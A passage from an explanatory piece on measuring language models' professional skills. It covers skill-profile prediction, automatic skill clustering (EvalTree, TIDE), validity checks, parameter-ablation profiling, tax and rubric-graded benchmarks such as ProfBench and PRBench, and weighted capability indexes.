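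For professional tasks, the main limitation is that medicine, law, business and engineering share one knowledge scale. A model could know every medical formula but no day-count conventions, and its level for applied sciences would not show the difference. To measure it, an evaluator would have to add a separate scale for each profession.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They compared a random forest (a prediction method that combines many decision trees) that used the ratings with two methods that used the questions' text: a random forest based on word embeddings and a fine-tuned Llama model.

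The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. AUROC is the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
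| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On new benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Predictions for reasoning models worsened most on unfamiliar material. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

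The 88% accuracy that Microsoft reports for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B may be this AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models on familiar tasks. If so, the figure doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct, and it doesn't apply to new tasks.

Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 abilities are separate. The random forest learned directly from the item ratings and the model's past successes, without using the model's skill profile. Zhou and colleagues also used a simple formula to predict success from the gaps between abilities and demands, which had an AUROC of 0.76. A second random forest, which used only an item's unusualness, length and guessability, reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of the predictive power therefore came from features that aren't skills.

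### Finding skills in the data

Some methods don't require experts to choose the skills in advance. Skill-Slices uses a language model to sort benchmark items into groups by skill. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, arrange the groups in a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model describes the skill each item requires.
2. A program turns the descriptions into embeddings.
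3. It splits the items into clusters with similar descriptions, then splits each cluster again.
4. A language model names each cluster.
5. A statistical test finds clusters where the tested model's accuracy is clearly below a chosen threshold.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that uses trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues also found that training Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at its weak clusters improved its score 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems. But the method doesn't correct for the number of tests. If a model were exactly at the threshold in all of 100 clusters, the method would flag about five as weaknesses at a 5% significance level.

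Grouping questions by similarity can put different skills in the same group. Questions about invoices may resemble one another even though some require only counting and others require a day-count convention. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tries to avoid this by using models' answers to choose how to split the questions. A language model proposes several splits without seeing how any model did. TIDE then favours those that make each model's results more uniform within a group and widen the differences between models.

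Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, so the variance of its results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the questions are split in half by topic and the model scores 70% on each half, the variance within each half is still 0.21, so the split doesn't reduce it. Another split separates 20 questions with large numbers, where the model scores 30%, from the other 80, where it scores 80%. This lowers the average variance within the groups, weighted by their size, to 0.17, so TIDE would select the second split.

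Chen and colleagues built trees from half the items in each of four benchmarks and checked them on the other half. The order of a model's weak groups was similar in both halves, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 1.00. Choosing randomly among the proposed splits was almost as consistent, but the weak groups it found averaged only 1.5 points below the model's overall accuracy, compared with 13.6 for TIDE.

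Some of the differences are in general skills. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored within 0.7 points of each other overall. GPT-5.4 was better at extracting people and locations but worse at basic arithmetic and counting touchdowns, and 41.2 points worse at calculations with large numbers.

However, the groups may be very small. A difference of seven questions out of 17 would produce the 41.2-point gap. In contract law, GPT-5.4's lead of 88.9% to 77.8% over Claude Opus 4.6 could be two questions out of 18. The largest gap among many small groups will also tend to overstate the true difference. An evaluator could test the finding about large numbers by writing templates that change only the size of the numbers.

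EvalTree and TIDE also place each item in only one group at each level of the tree. A group such as "microeconomic market reasoning" may mix knowledge of economics with calculation. These methods can suggest where to look, but separating the skills requires a skill map or changes to the questions.

### If all scores rise together, are the skills separate?

A common objection to skill profiles is that models good at one thing tend to be good at everything. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tested this on 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores are correlated. Models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, and one general factor explained much of this correlation. Larger models tended to score higher on that factor, with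 diminishing returns. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing, so the general factor didn't fully explain the correlations.

A year earlier, Burnell and colleagues had analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhou and colleagues think the conclusions most likely differed because the studies used different samples of models. Factors describe differences within a particular group of models, so they can change when the group changes.

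A common factor means that a model's score on one test helps predict its score on another, but not that both tests require the same skill. Large models trained on more data may know more finance and also count better, just as older children tend to have both larger vocabularies and larger feet. Scores can also rise together because both tests require something else, such as reading instructions. And if many of the models are versions of the same base model, they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

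Even when two scores are strongly correlated, a model's score on one can differ substantially from what the other predicts. Suppose counting and finance scores have a correlation of 0.9 across models, and finance scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Predictions of the finance score from the counting score would have a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 6.5 points. For one model in 20, the prediction would be off by more than about 13 points.

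Experiments on a single model are better evidence that two skills are separate than correlations across models are. If explaining a day-count convention to a model fixes some of its failures and giving it a calculator fixes others, the model has two different weaknesses, even if models that are good at one skill are usually good at the other. Training can also move skills in opposite directions. For example, further training on code made Llama 2 better at writing financial programs but slightly worse at extraction.

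The objection is still a good reason not to report separate skill scores that add no information beyond the total. To check for this, an evaluator can split each skill's items into two halves, then compare how well models' skill scores and total scores on the first halves predict their results on the second half for that skill. If the total predicts them just as well, the skill score adds little but noise. This can easily happen with only three questions per skill, even when the skills are separate.

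## Do the results predict real professional work?

A test can be hard, precise and free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A counting test has low construct validity if models fail it mainly because they misread the tables. Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict later results. Even a counting test with high construct validity may be a poor guide to how well a model would work in an accounts department.

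Benchmark users often skip both questions. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmark Profiling* that people tend to treat high accuracy as direct proof of the ability a benchmark is named after, although few have checked. They cite a 2025 review by Eriksson and colleagues for this.

### Two checks on a skill score

Scores on a skill test should agree with scores on other tests of the same skill, and they should differ from scores on tests of other skills. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. Suppose an evaluator gives the same 30 models several tests and gets these invented correlations:

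| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Counting in short questions, counting in long documents | 0.85 |
| Counting in short questions, day-count conventions in short questions | 0.60 |
| Counting in short questions, day-count conventions in long documents | 0.50 |

These results support the counting test because the two counting tests agree most closely even though their formats differ. If the second correlation were 0.90, the scores would seem to depend more on the format than on the skill.

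Strong models tend to do well at everything, so all the correlations may be high, and the evaluator should look at the differences between the correlations. The second check also works on a single model. If explaining a day-count convention to the model raises its counting score, the counting questions probably required knowledge of the convention too.

### Weakening one ability at a time

Kim and colleagues looked inside models to find out which abilities ten well-known benchmarks depend on. Their method has four steps:

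1. Define ten abilities, such as deduction and quantitative reasoning, and have OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each.
2. Estimate which of the model's parameters matter most for each set of questions.
3. For one ability at a time, set the most important 1.024% of the parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero.
4. Run the original and weakened models on the benchmarks and compare their accuracy.

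They then calculate an impact score:

impact = (original accuracy − weakened accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 0.1 means the model lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing. In one school problem, a woman walks for five minutes in each hour of an eight-hour working day, and the question is how long she walks in five days. The original model answered 200 minutes. A weakened version still wrote fluently but answered 12,000.

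The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Abilities with the most impact | Ability its name or reputation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Recalling facts (0.091), understanding relationships (0.087) | Quantitative reasoning: 0.060, joint sixth of ten |
| LogiQA (logic) | Ordering events in time and common sense (0.033 each) | Deduction: 0.019, fifth |
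| CommonsenseQA | Finding patterns (0.064), spatial reasoning (0.056) | Common sense: 0.026, joint last |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Quantitative reasoning (0.069), deduction (0.068) | Deduction: 0.068, second |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks require several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can require different ones. For example, Llama scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on Natural Questions Open, although people often group the two as tests of knowledge. Part of this gap comes from the format, since CommonsenseQA offers five options and Natural Questions Open requires an exact answer.

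The general conclusion is plausible, but the rankings of abilities are weak evidence. On GSM8K, the difference between recalling facts and quantitative reasoning is about two percentage points of accuracy, and the results have no margins of error. The published figures also conflict. When the researchers weakened recall of details from a passage, accuracy on Natural Questions Open fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Their formula gives an impact of 0.33, but their results table lists 0.09.

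Setting parameters to zero may damage a model in general as well as weaken the chosen ability. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen parameters would show how much of each drop in performance is general damage. The three models tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current frontier models may depend on different abilities.

Most evaluators can't change a commercial model's parameters, but they can learn what a test measures by changing its questions. If a "financial reasoning" test becomes easy once the prompt lists the relevant figures, it was mostly testing whether the model could extract those figures.

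### The objection from tax practice

Valid tests of each part of a job may still predict little about performance on the whole job. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *TaxPraBen* that tax benchmarks usually test language and calculation separately, while a real case often requires both. They argue that average scores across separate tests therefore overstate what some models can do in practice.

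Their own benchmark has 7,300 questions on Chinese taxation, including tax-planning cases. In one case, a company plans repairs costing 41 million yuan on equipment with a tax value of 80 million. Because the repairs cost more than half that value and extend the equipment's life by over two years, the company has to spread the deduction over five years. It can deduct only 0.68 million yuan this year, and it owes 14.83 million in tax.

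If the company postpones 10 million yuan of the work, the repairs fall below the 50% limit and it can deduct the remaining 31 million at once, which reduces its tax to 7.25 million. Finding this solution requires knowing the limit, seeing that the timing of the work can change which rule applies, and doing the arithmetic.

Hu and colleagues compared models' ranks on the planning cases with their average ranks on an earlier benchmark's separate number and text tasks:

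| Model | Score on number tasks (0 to 1) | Average rank on separate tasks | Score on tax planning (0 to 1) | Rank on tax planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5 | 0.042 | 5 | 0.039 | 16 |
| Yi | 0.024 | 8 | 0.016 | 18 |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 0.076 | 2 | 0.263 | 7 |

The scores suggest a simpler explanation for the sharp fall in ranks than a failure to combine skills. InternLM2.5 ranked fifth on the number tasks with a score of only 0.042, because most other models did even worse. A model that fails nearly all calculations should be expected to fail planning cases that depend on them. Averaging the ranks hid the low calculation score that pointed to this failure.

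The planning scores may also reflect problems with the output. Each score averages two measures: the share of figures that are exactly right and the similarity of the text to a reference answer. InternLM2.5 averaged 0.039, so its text similarity must have been below 0.08, compared with 0.65 in the researchers' worked example. Many of its answers were therefore probably empty, cut off or unreadable to the grading program. The benchmark limited these answers to 200 tokens.

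The overall rankings were also more stable than these three cases suggest. ERNIE-3.5, Grok-3 and ChatGPT were the top three on both benchmarks. Of the 19 models tested, 14 have between 6 and 9 billion parameters, and all are now old.

The objection is still right in principle, because a composition gap can make a model fail a task whose parts it can do separately. But it applies only to using separate tests for prediction, and their main use is diagnosis. A score on complete tax cases better estimates how many cases a model will get right, while separate tests help explain the failures. An evaluator who needs both can run the complete cases first and then test the parts of those the model failed.

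Separate measurements can support some predictions too, as the general-scales study showed, but its ratings described whole questions rather than a few isolated skills.

### Grading whole tasks with expert criteria

When templates can't cover open-ended work, evaluators can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes for one task. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion.

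For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task took 10 to 20 hours to prepare and has roughly 15 to 60 criteria. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how an international organisation raised money for vaccines on the capital markets and whether other causes could copy its approach.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns. Some criteria subtract points, for instance when a response discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

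Rubrics can therefore reward qualities that the invoice template can't test, such as choosing what to include, admitting uncertainty and warning about a risk the client didn't mention. Suppose a supplier asks whether to waive the interest on the late invoice. The contract names the euro money market, and the customer paid on 15 June. An expert might write these criteria, with weights from 1 to 4 as in ProfBench:

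| Criterion | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the interest as 282.67 euros | 4 | Extraction, domain knowledge, rule application, counting and calculation |
| States that this market counts actual days over a 360-day year | 3 | Domain knowledge |
| Compares the interest with the value of the customer's future orders | 3 | Judgement |
| Notes that local law may limit the interest | 2 | Domain knowledge and caution |
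| Puts the recommendation first | 1 | Style |

A memo that miscounts the days by one but meets the other criteria scores 9 out of 13, or 69%. A memo that uses a 365-day year fails the first two criteria and scores 46%. Without the second criterion, both memos would score 60%, and nobody could tell from the scores which memo had a knowledge gap and which had a counting error.

The example also shows why a rubric score isn't a success rate. A model that meets 69% of the criteria on every task may not produce a single memo that the supplier could use without corrections. Evaluators who want to predict usable work should also report how many responses meet all the essential criteria.

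### Can rubrics separate knowledge from general skill?

Published rubrics separate general skills from domain knowledge only roughly. Wang, Jung and colleagues label 62.9% of their criteria as reasoning, 34.1% as extraction and 3.0% as style. But one reasoning criterion in the vaccine task requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments, which a model could do by recalling a fact.

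Their experiment with documents is more informative. They ran two models with and without the source documents for each task:

| Model and type of criterion | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| o3, extraction | 60.4% | 43.3% |
| o3, reasoning | 61.8% | 54.8% |
| o4-mini, extraction | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 58.3% | 49.4% |

Removing the documents lowered the extraction scores about twice as much as the reasoning scores, so the labels seem to reflect a real difference. But o3 met 43.3% of the extraction criteria without any documents. It must have recalled some of the facts, inferred them or found them in the prompt, so a model can meet an "extraction" criterion using domain knowledge.

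Akyürek and colleagues sort their criteria by professional standards, such as financial accuracy, handling uncertainty and applying the law to the facts. The last is close to rule application. A failure on legal accuracy, however, could come from not knowing the law or from misreading the client's situation. Grouping the criteria by topic revealed large differences between models. On one group about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. The scores don't show why Grok-4 was weak there, but an open-book run of the same tasks would help explain it.

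Grading also adds uncertainty. On PRBench, the grader model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but both kappas were only about 0.6. On ProfBench, human graders reached 0.91. Disagreement like PRBench's affects a total score over thousands of criteria less than it affects the score for a small category.

### Recent scores on whole tasks

Several newer tests cover work of this kind. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) has 1,346 expert-written tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and healthcare. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance but 42.84% in science and engineering. Microsoft Research's *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a Chinese exam, with 7,118 criteria that a program can check. Snorkel AI lists results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows with verifiable outcomes.

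| Test | Best score | Date of results |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 65.9% (GPT-5) | 2025 |
| PRBench, hard questions | 39% in finance, 37% in law (GPT-5 models) | November 2025 |
| *Xpertbench* | 66% | April 2026 |
| *Mind the Gap* | 68.8% (GPT-5.5 in the Codex agent) | June 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | 46.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Late 2026 |

On Agents' Last Exam, Qwen 4 (46.7%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (45.9%) scored too close to Fable 5.2 to support a ranking. The older scores in the table don't show what current models can do. NVIDIA updated its ProfBench leaderboard in June 2026, but the models on it received only the prompt, without the source documents, so their scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 65.9%.

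The scores also don't estimate the share of ordinary work that models can do. ProfBench and Xpertbench looked for tasks that were difficult for strong models. PRBench's hard questions are those on which the tested models had the lowest average scores, so low scores on them partly reflect how they were chosen. A company that wants a prediction should test models on a random sample of its own files, including the easy cases.

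The software around a model also affects its score. On the office exam, GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% when it had to write its code in one attempt. It scored 68.8% inside Codex, which let it run and correct its code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6% in one attempt and 53.0% inside Claude Code. The models were nearly tied in one attempt but about 16 points apart inside their coding tools, so a test of the models alone would not have predicted which complete system did better.

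Task length also matters. Pham, Wang and colleagues found in *AnalystBench* that GPT-5.1 met over 90% of the quality criteria for executive summaries but did much worse on reports that combine large amounts of material. Success on a short version of a job may therefore not predict success on the full job.

### Do weighted parts represent a job?

Some evaluators combine separate tests into a single score for a profession. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for six fields: finance, law, healthcare, engineering, economics, and strategy and operations. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each capability's weight reflects how often it appears in a field's real tasks, based on a classification of work activities similar to O\*NET.

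| Capability | Test | Weight in law | Weight in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | AA-Omniscience | 30% | 25% |
| Not inventing facts | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% |
| Office work with several steps | AA-Briefcase | 25% | 30% |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | 15% | 15% |
| Using business software | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 10% |
| Reading long documents | GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% |

The indexes separate knowledge of the field from other capabilities, which is useful for diagnosis, but they are harder to defend as measures of different professions. The methodology describes HLE-Diamond as a test of valuation in finance, statutory interpretation in law and clinical reasoning in medicine. Unless each index uses different HLE-Diamond questions, the same reasoning score counts towards all three. Leaving aside AA-Omniscience, shared scores could make up half the weight of the law and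 finance indexes. A high correlation between those two indexes would then come partly from the shared scores and would not show that models good at law are also good at finance.

Another problem with weighting by frequency is that a rare step can decide the result. In the invoice task, four of the nine operations are look-ups and only one is recalling the market's convention. If each operation has equal weight, a model that performs all of them correctly except that one scores 8 out of 9, or 89%. But it gets the interest wrong on every such invoice unless it guesses the convention.

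A weighted average also lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another. Take two invented models and treat their scores on the six parts of the law index as success rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Not inventing facts | 20% | 70% |
| Each of the other five parts | 80% | 70% |
| Law index | 71% | 70% |
| Chance of getting all six parts right, if they are independent | 7% | 12% |

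Model A has the higher index, but Model B is almost twice as likely to complete a task that requires all six parts. The average is a reasonable summary if each task uses mostly one capability. The product is more accurate for a legal brief, where one invented case can ruin the document.

Artificial Analysis warns that the indexes may not suit every use, and its methodology includes no comparison with results at work. A law firm could make that comparison by giving a dozen models 200 tasks drawn at random from closed files and having lawyers record which responses they could use after a brief check. It could then test whether the law index predicts the models' success better than a general average or each model's weakest component score. If the firm adjusts the index's weights to fit these results, it should check the new weights on other tasks and other models, because six weights can easily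 fit a dozen models by chance.
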